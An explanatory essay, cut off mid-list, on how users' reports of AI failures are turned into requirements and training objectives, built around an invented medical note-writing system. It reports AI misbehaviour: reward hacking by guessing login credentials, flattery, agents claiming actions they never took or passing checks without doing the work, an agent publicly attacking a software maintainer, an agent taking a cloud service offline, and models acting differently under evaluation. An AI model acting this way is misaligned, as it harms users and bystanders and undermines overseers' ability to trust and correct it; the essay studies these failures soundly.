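# How users' accounts of AI failures, and of what they want instead, become objectives for AI systems

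## Why developers ask users what went wrong

Developers of AI systems collect complaints and wishes from users and try to change how the systems behave in response. They gather these through interviews, diaries, workshops, audits that users run themselves, and feedback forms inside the products. Some become written requirements, some become test cases, and some become part of the score that a system is trained to raise. Medicine and aviation have run comparable reporting schemes for decades. AI adds a difficulty because most current AI products learn their behaviour from data or feedback instead of following rules that someone wrote down. An engineer who receives a complaint about ordinary software can look for the faulty lines of code. A learned system usually has no such lines, so the engineer has to work out which data, ratings or instructions produced the behaviour.

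### How a learned system gets its behaviour

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their behaviour in stages. The developer first trains a network to predict text across a very large body of documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two recent versions of Claude says this text included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. At this stage, a network can continue a piece of writing but has no particular tendency to help anyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages. OpenAI trains the network further on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the highly rated kinds of response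 more likely and the others less likely.

People cannot read every response that a model produces during training, so developers have raters judge a sample. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. The reward model then scores responses that no person has seen.

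*RubricArmor*, a paper on grading criteria that a model writes, sets out the arithmetic. Write x for a query, y for a response, π_θ for the language model with its adjustable parameters θ, and s(x, y) for the score. *RubricArmor* (2026) then gives the aim of training as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

Developers train a model by searching for the parameters that give the highest average score over a collection of queries D. That average is the training objective. What users want affects it only through the queries in D and the scoring rule s, both of which the developer supplies.

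The scoring rule can also start from written text. OpenAI publishes a long description of intended behaviour, the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a target to train toward and evaluate against. Anthropic's counterpart is a document it calls a constitution. Anthropic has Claude generate practice conversations from it and rank possible responses by it, and both can go into the training of later models. For a single query the developer may use a rubric, a list of checkable criteria. Another model marks each criterion 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and in the simplest version the score is the share of the m criteria that the response passes:

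$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v(x,y,c_i)$$

In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) favour rubrics, which at least show readers what is being rewarded, because a single score derived from human preferences is hard to interpret and does not distinguish between the several qualities that make a response good.

### Why the objective is a stand-in

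In an invented example, a doctor uses an AI note-writer, which listens to a consultation and drafts the entry for the patient's record. The patient has taken a drug for years and now has to reduce the dose in steps over several weeks. The doctor reads the draft and writes to the developer, "it left out how to come off the drug". In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that doctors in a large American hospital system had sent about a real product of this kind. One complaint was that its instructions for tapering medication lacked detail.

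Suppose the developer had trained the note-writer on a rubric with five criteria: the note names the drug, gives the current dose, records the reason for stopping, invents nothing and fits on a page. The draft without the schedule for reducing the dose passes all five and scores 1. A draft with the full schedule runs onto a second page and scores 0.8. Training would push the system towards the first draft, although nobody at the company wanted that, because the rubric covers length but not the schedule. If the developer adds a sixth criterion, "states how to reduce the dose", each draft passes five of six and they tie at 0.83. The developer still has to decide that the schedule matters more than the page limit, and give it more weight.

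Human ratings are a different kind of proxy for what people want. A rater who spends a minute comparing two notes about a patient may well choose the tidier one, and never learns what happened to the patient. Researchers often overlook the difference between a choice and the values behind it. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, in which 82% of the papers used preferences as a substitute for values and 79% did not define values.

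Companies train commercial systems on several reward signals at once. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the response. It says the relative weights shape the result, so a signal that looks harmless by itself can do damage in combination with others. This happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users. A scoring rule can also contain a mistake. While training Claude to operate computers, Anthropic found that some practice tasks had inadvertently rewarded guessing login credentials, and that related behaviour then appeared in tasks outside the training set. The company removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

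If a model were capable enough to infer good behaviour from an instruction like "be helpful and safe", developers might not need to ask users what went wrong. OpenAI accepts up to a point that a model can do this in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but not where people disagree about which trade-off to make. Anthropic leans further towards the model's own judgement. Its *Claude's Constitution* argues that rules often fail to anticipate situations, and that training on even a narrow rule can shift behaviour far outside the rule's subject. The invented case gives some support to both positions. A model with good medical knowledge would probably include a reduction schedule without a criterion telling it to, but medical knowledge can't settle how long this doctor's notes should be, or whether the software may add a schedule that the doctor never spoke.

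### Why tests before release do not find everything

The developer also supplies D, the collection of queries. Training and tests share a weakness here, because somebody has to think of a situation before it can be included. OpenAI checks a new model with standing sets of test questions, hands-on trials by its own experts, safety evaluations and small trials among real users. It calls the test questions a proxy for usefulness and says it cannot predict every issue. It also says that real use includes many rare circumstances, some of which appear only when very many people use a system. Anthropic reports that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents, and that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of test runs. Tests are also harder to rely on because some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in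 each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

Effort alone does not remove the problem, as a real note-writer called Hyperscribe illustrates. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking rubrics for 823 cases. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Hyperscribe. The median score rose from 84% to about 95% across seven versions of the product, but 22 of the 107 comments from live use were about the controls and the flow of a session. One doctor, for example, had to resume a paused recording before stopping it. The rubrics graded notes, so a broken button could not lower a score, however many cases the clinicians added.

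That doctor found the fault without any special skill, just by using the product for a working day. Other users know about things the developer's staff don't, such as a medical specialty, a dialect, a local rule or their own illness. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that people's own reports can therefore reveal problems nobody knew to look for, and they propose standing channels that pool such reports over time.

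### From an experience to changed behaviour

Several steps separate the doctor's irritation from a better note-writer. The first is the *experience* of looking for the reduction schedule and not finding it. The doctor then gives an *account* of what the system did, what they expected and what followed. The account becomes a *report* when the doctor submits it through a channel set up to receive it. If many reports resemble one another, they may reveal a *pattern* in how the system behaves beyond one consultation. Somebody at the company then writes a *requirement*, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to check. The requirement enters the *training objective* when the developer builds it into the score, for instance as a new line in a rubric. The last step is *changed behaviour*, which the developer has to look for in new notes, because a system can score higher without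 serving the doctor any better.

In practice, user feedback does not always lead to a written requirement and then to a training objective. A thumbs-down can feed directly into the objective without any account of what was wrong or any written requirement. Other complaints lead to repairs that don't involve training. When Hyperscribe recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own, Shah and colleagues rewrote the instructions given to the model with each transcript to distinguish between patient, clinician and relatives. They also switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at separating voices. Complaints of that kind then fell to two. Developers who build a commercial product on another company's model may only be able to make this kind of repair.

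### What the developer would still need to know

A developer who acted immediately on the doctor's nine-word message would be guessing. Most basically, the developer doesn't know whether anybody said the schedule aloud. If the doctor did, the system lost it at some step. A note-writer that transcribes "five milligrams" incorrectly needs a different repair from one that transcribes it correctly but drops it when condensing the transcript. Hyperscribe turns sound into a transcript, the transcript into a list of things to record, and that list into chart entries, and its logs let engineers see which step introduced an error.

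The developer also cannot assume that the schedule is missing. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial products and confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of them. It used AI models to search for errors and then to try to refute each one. In a sample of the suspected errors that were rejected, a quarter were rejected because the supposedly missing fact was elsewhere in the same note. The doctor may likewise have looked under "medication" when the software had put the schedule under "plan".

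Shah and colleagues sort the results of their investigations into six kinds, and the invented complaint could end in any of them:

| What the developer finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The doctor dictated the schedule and the system dropped it while condensing | An engineering fix |
| The message does not show which consultation it concerns | A question back to the doctor |
| The schedule is in the note, under another heading | An explanation of how the product arranges notes |
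| Nobody spoke the schedule, and the doctor expected the software to supply a standard one | A request for a new feature |
| The clinic's own template has no place for it | A change to that clinic's settings |
| The schedule vanishes in some recordings for no visible reason | A longer technical investigation |

Only some of these findings would justify changing the training objective. If the fault lay in one clinic's template, training the system to write longer medication sections would lengthen the notes at every other clinic and still leave this doctor without a medication schedule.

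The developer would also want to know what was at stake and how often the problem happens. Stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous, while with others the missing lines are a nuisance. If the doctor noticed the gap before signing, the patient came to no harm, but another doctor might not notice. A single message is almost no evidence of frequency. In the hospital data, Dai and colleagues counted 467 written comments on 50,123 consultations, and 415 of the 470 doctors sent none. Some of those 415 may have had no trouble, and others may have corrected the note without commenting. The researchers therefore treat the comments as signs that problems exist and draw no conclusion about how common those problems are.

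### What went wrong and what is wanted

Suppose the developer has established that the doctor dictated the schedule, the system dropped it, and the note was worse as a result. The developer still doesn't know what the doctor wants instead. The doctor might want every step of the reduction written out, or one line that points to the clinic's standard schedule. They might prefer a warning on the screen ("you mentioned stopping this drug; no schedule recorded") and a note as short as before. The patient, who never uses the software but has to follow the schedule, might care much more about a plain sheet to take home. Each of these would answer the complaint but give the developer a different requirement.

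Some readings of the complaint would make the product more dangerous. A developer who took it to mean "always include a reduction schedule" could end up rewarding the system for inventing one that nobody had mentioned. The doctor did not ask for that, but nothing in the complaint rules it out. Note-writing products already fill gaps with invented content. Two of the three that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone.

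Developers also cannot infer a failure from a preference. Suppose the same doctor had told an interviewer a month earlier, "I like short notes". The preference is sincere, but the developer cannot tell from it which of last week's notes were too brief. Shortening the notes in response may even help to cause a failure, if the reduction schedule is among the details cut. Hyperscribe's users complained both of notes that nearly transcribed the conversation and of notes that compressed it too far, and Shah and colleagues concluded that no level of detail is right for everyone.

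Hegemann and colleagues offer terms that help explain why. They distinguish values, which guide a person across situations, from goals, which belong to a particular task, and preferences, which rank the available options. The doctor values the patient's safety, has the goal of getting this patient off this drug, and prefers one form of note to another. They point out that knowing a person's goal may not reveal the value behind it. In their example, an assistant has an accurate record of its user's past choices and refuses a student's request for more time because the user has refused such requests before. But this student had a family emergency, and the user would have said yes. A note-writer that had learned from the doctor approving a hundred short notes would be in much the same position on the day the schedule mattered.

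## What counts as a failure, and by whose standard

A complaint such as "it left out how to come off the drug" implies that the note-writing system should have done something else, but "should" can refer to different standards. One is the developer's specification, meaning all the requirements or principles that describe intended behaviour. Another is the user's expectation of how the system would handle the task, including the parts the user never spelled out. A third is that the system should avoid harming the user or anyone else. A failure is behaviour that falls short of one of these standards, so a claim that a system failed is incomplete until somebody names the standard.

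Any two of the standards can disagree. Suppose the developer specifies that a note contains only what somebody said aloud, but the doctor assumes that the software will fill in the standard reduction schedule. A note without the schedule meets the specification but not the doctor's expectation. Specification and harm can disagree too. Under the invented rubric's one-page limit, a note that leaves out a dictated schedule can meet the specification and still harm the patient, while a note that runs two lines over breaks the specification without hurting anyone. Expectation and harm disagree when software asks the doctor to confirm every trivial edit, which is not what the doctor expected of an assistant but injures no one.

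### Failure, incident, hazard and flaw

Several related terms come from safety engineering and computer security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting problems with AI, defines a *flaw* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and security specialists call much the same thing a vulnerability. An *incident* is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The note-writer's tendency to drop schedules is a flaw. If a clinic's doctors sign the note-writer's notes without reading them, the clinic has a hazard, and if a patient falls ill as a result, that is an incident.

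The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, uses a narrower standard. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* counts an event as an AI incident only if it causes actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could have caused harm is an AI hazard. A doctor who spots the missing schedule before signing has therefore seen a failure that the OECD would call a hazard. The definition of an incident covers harm from the *use* of a system as well as from its malfunction, so somebody can cause an incident with a system that did exactly what its developer and user wanted.

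Outages and limits of ability are separate cases. When its servers are down, the note-writer produces no note to judge, although patients may still suffer from the delay. Being unable to follow a consultation in Welsh is a limit, but if the note-writer responded with a fluent English note full of guesses, that would be a failure by all three standards.

### A definition built on what users expected

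*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Georgia Tech, gives the fullest definition of failure based on users' expectations. It covers AI agents, which carry out long tasks, such as changing a program's code, without waiting for approval at each step. A "delegation failure" occurs when an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations of how it should do the work. An agent that finishes the job but deletes files without asking has failed. A poor result counts as a failure only if the agent's own conduct caused it.

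The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. To count as a failure report, a post had to describe a task someone gave an agent, something specific the agent did, and how that violated the poster's expectations, stated or unstated. It also had to include a passage supporting each of these elements. Doing more than was requested counted as a failure, as did claiming to have finished work the agent had not done. The researchers excluded general complaints ("the agent is annoying"), success stories, promotions, hypothetical cases, outages, slow responses, and tasks beyond the model's ability. Their rule for doubtful cases was to record no failure.

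These rules exclude an agent that cannot fix a bug but include one that cannot fix it and reports that it has. They work less well for delays. Slow service is excluded, but the largest single category consists of agents that keep running without making progress. Such reports were most frequent in communities whose members run small models on their own machines, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that unstable resources may be the reason. Some of the reported failures could therefore be infrastructure problems that looked to users like bad conduct.

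In all, 4,367 posts described at least one failure. They contained 6,623 instances, meaning passages that each describe one. The resulting classification, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups:

| Group | Categories | Share of instances | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 3 | 29.0% | Runs on without progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence failure | 4 | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
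| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | Reports actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 6 | 15.7% | Does work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norm violation | 4 | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | Discloses data beyond the session |
| Deceptive optimization | 1 | 1.9% | Passes the check without doing the job |

One researcher read posts in each community until finding fifteen that described a failure, and the team drafted its first categories from those 120 posts. A language model, GPT-5.1, then read progressively larger samples of the collection. Its prompt contained the definition and the draft list, and it proposed a new category when a genuine failure fitted none of the existing ones. The researcher reviewed every proposal. This procedure added six categories, and the team stopped when a round produced nothing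 new. But the model followed the same exclusion rules as the people, so further rounds could not have found a kind of complaint that those rules excluded.

The same model then classified the whole collection, and the team kept labels to which it gave a confidence score of at least 0.7. To check the model, two researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing its answers. Averaged across the categories, precision was 0.95, so about 95% of the model's labels matched those the researchers agreed on. Recall was 0.66, so the model found about two thirds of the failures the researchers found.

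So the true number of posts describing a failure is probably higher than 4,367, but the check cannot show by how much. Seventy of the 95 posts checked were ones the model had already tagged. The other 25 were a random sample, which would contain less than one failure report on average at the rate the model found across the whole collection. Recall on ordinary posts could therefore be well below 0.66.

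Over the eighteen months, adherence failures fell from 31.4% of instances to 20.7%, while termination and resource failures rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions, so users handed over larger tasks, in which an agent has more opportunity to waste time and money. The figures fit this explanation but don't confirm it, since one group's share can grow just because another's shrinks, and nobody counted failures per task. The shares also don't show which failures users encounter most often. When the researchers surveyed 73 users, the categories' ranking on Reddit was unrelated to how many users had experienced each.

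### A definition built on harm

The list of failures depends on how failure is defined. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, count a breakdown between a person and an agent only if it has negative consequences for people "using or encountering" the agent. They took 950 candidate cases from two public databases of AI incidents and discarded 255, including 52 in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. From the remaining 695 they derived 12 kinds of failure. In the most common kind, with 261 cases, the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. In 224 cases, people could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it.

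None of the 12 is about an agent that only wastes time or computing power, although such waste makes up most of the largest group on Reddit. Wang and colleagues include unhealthy dependence on an agent, but MANDATE has no category for it. A dependent user may be getting exactly what they expect. Some of the contrast must come from the sources, since the incident databases rely on media reports and journalists have little reason to write about an agent stuck in a loop. Even so, developers would fix different things depending on which list they worked through.

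### Hard cases

MANDATE has categories for excessive flattery or apology (89 instances) and for agreeing with a user who is wrong (90), but the reports came from people who minded these replies. Someone who enjoyed them would have had nothing to post, and might have pressed the thumbs-up button. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, looking for exchanges that could leave a person with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the average. The researchers had no ratings of alternative replies to the same messages, so they could not test whether those users would have liked an honest answer less. *Sycophantic Chatbots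 Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) nonetheless attributes chatbots' tendency to flatter to training on feedback from users who reward agreement.

MANDATE's wording goes beyond expectation in its category for agreement, which applies when the agent defers to the user even though the evidence shows that the user is wrong. The agent is doing what the user wants, so this counts as a failure only because Mittal and colleagues also judge the agent by its accuracy.

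**The user drawn into a delusion.** *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by chatbot use, by their own or their families' account. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or undue agreement, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Complaints of this kind tend to come late. Micky Small, a ChatGPT user, went to a beach for a sunset date with someone who never arrived, and described it to reporters afterwards (CBS News, *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*). Some people may never complain. Of the 185 reports of harm in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 40.5% mentioned loss of insight, and some came from people other than the user. In Sharma and colleagues' data, even conversations in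 which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs had above-average ratings.

If the standard is what the user expected at the time, many of these conversations contained no failure. A developer could instead ask what the user would say with accurate beliefs and time to reflect. Sharma and colleagues' measure is close to this second standard, since it concerns whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgements and actions fit their own values. But someone else then has to decide what is accurate while the user still disagrees.

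*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) relies entirely on an outside judge, the language model Claude Opus 4.6, to decide what counts as a failure. The judge identified failures in 62,557 of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of those, the failure was invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Failures were much rarer when newer models answered 2,000 of the same queries, but most were still invisible. Potts and Sudhof measured the judge's reliability by comparing it with a second language model. They could not ask the users, so in the most common pattern, where the user left abruptly, the user may have given up or may have got what they came for.

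A refusal can be correct and still annoy the user. Suppose the doctor asks the note-writing software to add a chest examination to the note of a telephone consultation, and it declines. The software has met any sensible specification and avoided a false record, but the doctor is irritated. MANDATE's category for needless requests for permission applies only where acting alone was "clearly appropriate", but its category for ignoring an explicit instruction has no such condition, so read literally it covers this refusal. A developer who trained on such complaints without checking whether the instruction was proper would be rewarding false records. Sharma and colleagues raise a related case, in which a user hands over a moral decision. A reply that leaves the user in charge might decline or turn the question back to the user's own values, which some users will presumably find annoying too.

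**A system that works as designed but surprises its users.** Meta's AI app had a public feed called Discover. Wang and colleagues report that it exposed medical questions, legal concerns and details of intimate relationships from people who were not fully aware that they were publishing them. The app would have met a specification that only required it to publish shared conversations, but not one that required users to understand what they were sharing. Under either specification, the app failed by the standard of its users, who had expected privacy. The fix is to change the app's screens and settings, since training the model to write better answers would not have kept anything private.

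An AI system's failure can harm people who never used the system. In one case described by Wang and colleagues, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected code because an autonomous agent had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. In another, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was trying to fix a bug and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent.

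Mittal and colleagues instructed their classifier to judge only the author's own experience and to look for a breach of expectations about delegated work. The volunteer had delegated nothing. If the agent's owner had complained on Reddit about the post, the complaint could have counted as a report of work outside the task. Under these rules, the harm to the volunteer is recorded only if the owner objects to it. The OECD's definition fits this case more easily because it covers direct and indirect harm to any person. Wang and colleagues' phrase, "encountering" an agent, describes the volunteer well enough but only loosely describes the customers who lost their cloud service, whom the researchers also included.

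### Who gets to define failure

Muravyov and Cila (2026), writing about robots in *Designing with Fallibility*, argue that whoever defines failure has already partly set the objective. Calling something a failure assumes a particular picture of success, they say, and no single picture is valid for everyone. In the research they discuss, designers' interpretations carry more weight than those of users, whom the studies often treat as sources of data. Researchers often study failure to make people accept robots or to save companies money, and then tend to leave out the concerns of bystanders. Methods can also narrow the definition. One experiment on the severity of robot failures excluded four participants because they might not have noticed the fault, which removed unnoticed failures from the results. Muravyov and Cila chose their literature to develop a theory and did not survey the field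 systematically, so their essay cannot establish how common these practices are.

The same argument applies to learned systems, because they are trained against a scoring rule. Suppose a developer turned MANDATE's 23 categories into a rubric with one criterion each. Training would push an agent to stop when it was making no progress, keep to the task and report its actions accurately. No criterion would protect a stranger's reputation for the stranger's own sake, so an agent whose owner had asked it to attack the volunteer could score full marks. The omission would come from the scope of the study, without anyone having decided that bystanders do not matter.

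People cannot compare reports of AI failures without some agreement on terms. If one company counts every annoyance and another counts only injuries, their totals cannot show whose product is safer. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing systems for reporting problems with AI and found that some accept only vulnerabilities, others only incidents, and others nearly everything. The systems' categories of flaws and harms are also hard to match with one another. The OECD similarly argues that regulators need common terms to work together across borders, though its definitions leave each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents to cover.

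A shared vocabulary can allow for more than one standard. The form that Longpre and colleagues propose accepts reports of flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, and has the reporter classify the problem at the start. A reporting channel could also record who judged the behaviour (a user, a bystander or the developer) and by what standard, so that analysts can compare reports made on the same basis. The developer would still have to choose which of those judgements to train on, including where users want opposite things. The broad definition of a flaw also includes breaches of an "implicit" policy, and whoever receives the report has to decide whose policy that is.

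## Interviews and diaries, and what people can tell

Developers can ask users what they expected from a system and how it fell short. But users can describe only the failures they noticed and still remember, and they may be wrong about the causes. These weaknesses need different remedies. For example, a well-chosen question can help a doctor recall a forgotten note, but no question can recover an error the doctor never noticed.

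### What users notice

Blind people who use AI to describe photographs offer a clear test of whether users notice AI errors, because sighted researchers can compare the descriptions with the photographs. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app called VisionPal for two weeks. Participants took photos, and GPT-4o described each one in a sentence and answered their questions about it. The researchers found no invented details in 91.8% of the descriptions, but 22.2% of the answers were wrong. Answers about text and graphics were worse, with 34.6% containing at least one invented detail, such as a wrong address, cooking time or dose of medicine.

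Participants were still fairly satisfied, rating their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 on average and their trust at 3.76. Low satisfaction ratings were rare and typically came from people who already had some idea of the right answer. One man gave the lowest rating after the app misread a seat number on a plane, which caused confusion while he was boarding. Someone who heard the wrong dose might never have discovered the error.

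The ratings were still somewhat informative, because users could apparently tell a poor system from a better one even though they missed individual errors in the better one. In the group's earlier diary study, which used an older captioning model, only 32% of descriptions received the top mark for accuracy, and satisfaction averaged 2.76. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models. But blind users still have difficulty checking descriptions, which *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) calls a fundamental challenge.

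Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, asked 26 blind people how they catch errors in AI apps that describe images. When an app suggested that a package was an ice pop, one participant felt the wrapping and knew it was corn on the cob. Another was sitting in a familiar bar and knew it didn't sell the brands the app listed. Some asked sighted people, and some tried a second app, though one person's two apps disagreed about whether an object was a clock or a hat. Participants tended to avoid using the apps for tasks where they couldn't easily check the answer, such as looking for stains on clothes. A developer who counted the errors in these interviews would therefore learn mostly about situations where blind people can check the answer another way.

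Sighted users have the same trouble when nothing in front of them contradicts the output. A doctor who reads a fluent note at the end of the day can check it only against their memory of the consultation. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of research on speech recognition in medical notes, concludes that mistakes in drug names, measurements and negation persist. If the software turned "do not stop" into "stop", the sentence would still read well. One evaluation the review cites found a word error rate of about 7.4% in computer-generated notes, against 0.4% for professional transcription.

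The most serious AI failures may also be the hardest to notice. In the summer of 2026, Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users of AI agents short scenarios illustrating the 23 kinds of failure in their classification. The users rated how serious each kind was and how easy it would be to notice. The rank correlation (ρ) between the two ratings was −0.61, on a scale where 1 means the orders match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. So the kinds that users rated most serious tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users rated bypassing a security control the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5.

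Nearly half of these ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating, so the result partly reflects what people imagine. Raters may also have judged some failures serious because those failures would be easy to miss. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, but this is almost inevitable, since people can't report experiencing a failure they overlooked.

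### What users remember

Before seeing any scenarios, each of the 73 participants described an occasion when an agent failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 gave a specific account that fitted the researchers' definition of a failure, and the others were vague or general. Together the accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Each participant then read five scenarios, each about a different kind, and said whether this had ever happened to them. At least one person said yes for each of the 23 kinds.

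How often people recalled a failure had almost no relation to how many had experienced it. The rank correlation was −0.060, about as weak as the one for Reddit posts (0.031). The clearest example is excessive flattery or apology. Of the 16 people who read a scenario about it, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 people had mentioned it unprompted.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that people need cues to remember the range of failures they have met. That is probably true, but the opening question asked for only one occasion. If 36 people each named one kind of failure at random, with all 23 equally likely, they would cover about 18 kinds on average, so poor memory would have to explain a drop from about 18 to 14, rather than from 23 to 14. People who can tell only one story presumably choose a striking one. A user may also remember the flattery but not think of it as a failure to do the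 task. People answer an open question with the failures they find worth telling, so a developer cannot use the number of stories about each failure to estimate how often it happens.

The answers to the scenarios have weaknesses too. Only 14 to 17 people judged each kind of failure, and 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true share between about 54% and 96%. Exposure of private information counts as experienced because one person out of 14 had seen it. With only 23 kinds to rank, there could also still be a modest positive correlation, perhaps 0.35, between what people recall and what they have experienced. More than three quarters of the participants worked in software engineering or research, and 60% had a postgraduate or professional degree, so less technical users might notice and remember different things. The answers are also all self-reported, and someone who reads a vivid scenario may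 come to believe that a half-remembered event was the same thing.

### Why people describe effects better than causes

If the doctor noticed the missing schedule and remembers it well, they will probably have an answer when asked why the software left it out. Psychological research gives reasons to be careful with that answer. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected experiments in which people confidently gave wrong explanations for their own behaviour. In one, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when an interviewer suggested it.

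In another experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. Before giving the real hint, Maier showed some people a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

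Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked about a cause work out what would plausibly have produced the result, rather than remembering what went on in their minds. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in a further experiment. Participants judged a job applicant from a file in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk. They then estimated how each fact had influenced their judgements. A separate group, who had never seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence theirs.

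Participants' estimates of what affected their judgement of the applicant's intelligence correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much participants liked her, the correlation for their own estimates was −0.31. The two groups' answers were very similar in both cases, so having made the judgement gave participants no visible advantage. Participants did well on intelligence because their culture has fairly clear rules about what counts as a sign of it.

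The theory is compatible with trusting much of what people report. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own histories and what they are attending to, and know their feelings and plans better than an observer does. A doctor can therefore reliably report looking under "plan", finding nothing, feeling annoyed and typing the schedule in by hand.

The doctor may not know what caused the omission. Nisbett and Wilson studied people's explanations of themselves, but a doctor explaining a note-writer is, if anything, worse placed, because the process took place inside a machine. Like the outsiders who never saw the file, the doctor can only judge what sounds plausible. "It drops things when I talk fast" might be right, or the fault might lie in the step that condenses the transcript. One of the blind participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study similarly reasoned that the app at the bar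 had assumed one tequila must stand next to another and made up a brand. That is a sensible guess about a language model, but nobody tested it.

Users who are wrong about why an AI system failed may also never complain. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers watched people attempt set tasks with AI agents and questioned them when they got stuck. Some thought they had a technical problem at their own end, and some rated the agent favourably despite getting stuck. A developer who waited for reports would be unlikely to hear from either group.

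Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion has limits, several of which they state themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong (though their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports). Some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The experiments also did not test people trained in introspection or interrupted mid-thought. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports as evidence, above all those that people give while still working on a task. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats that dispute as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of the 1977 paper mixed, because psychologists constantly cited it but no experimental programme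 had continued its work. An interviewer can leave the dispute unsettled, record the doctor's theory as a theory, and ask an engineer to check it against the logs.

### Asking about one occasion

"What do you think of the software?" invites a general impression. The psychologist John Flanagan developed an alternative during the Second World War, when he wanted to find out what made military pilots effective. He asked pilots to think of an occasion in combat when they had personally felt disorientation or strong vertigo, and to describe what they "saw, heard, or felt" that brought it on. Flanagan (1954), in *The critical incident technique*, later published the method for general use. As Woolsey (1986), in *The Critical Incident Technique*, summarises it, factual reports of behaviour are better than ratings and opinions, and only events that made a significant difference should count. Applied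 to the note-writer, her five steps would look like this:

1. State the aim of the activity in everyday words, for example "a note from which another doctor could safely continue the treatment".
2. Decide who will report and which events qualify. Doctors who used the product in the past month might describe times when a note clearly helped or hindered that aim.
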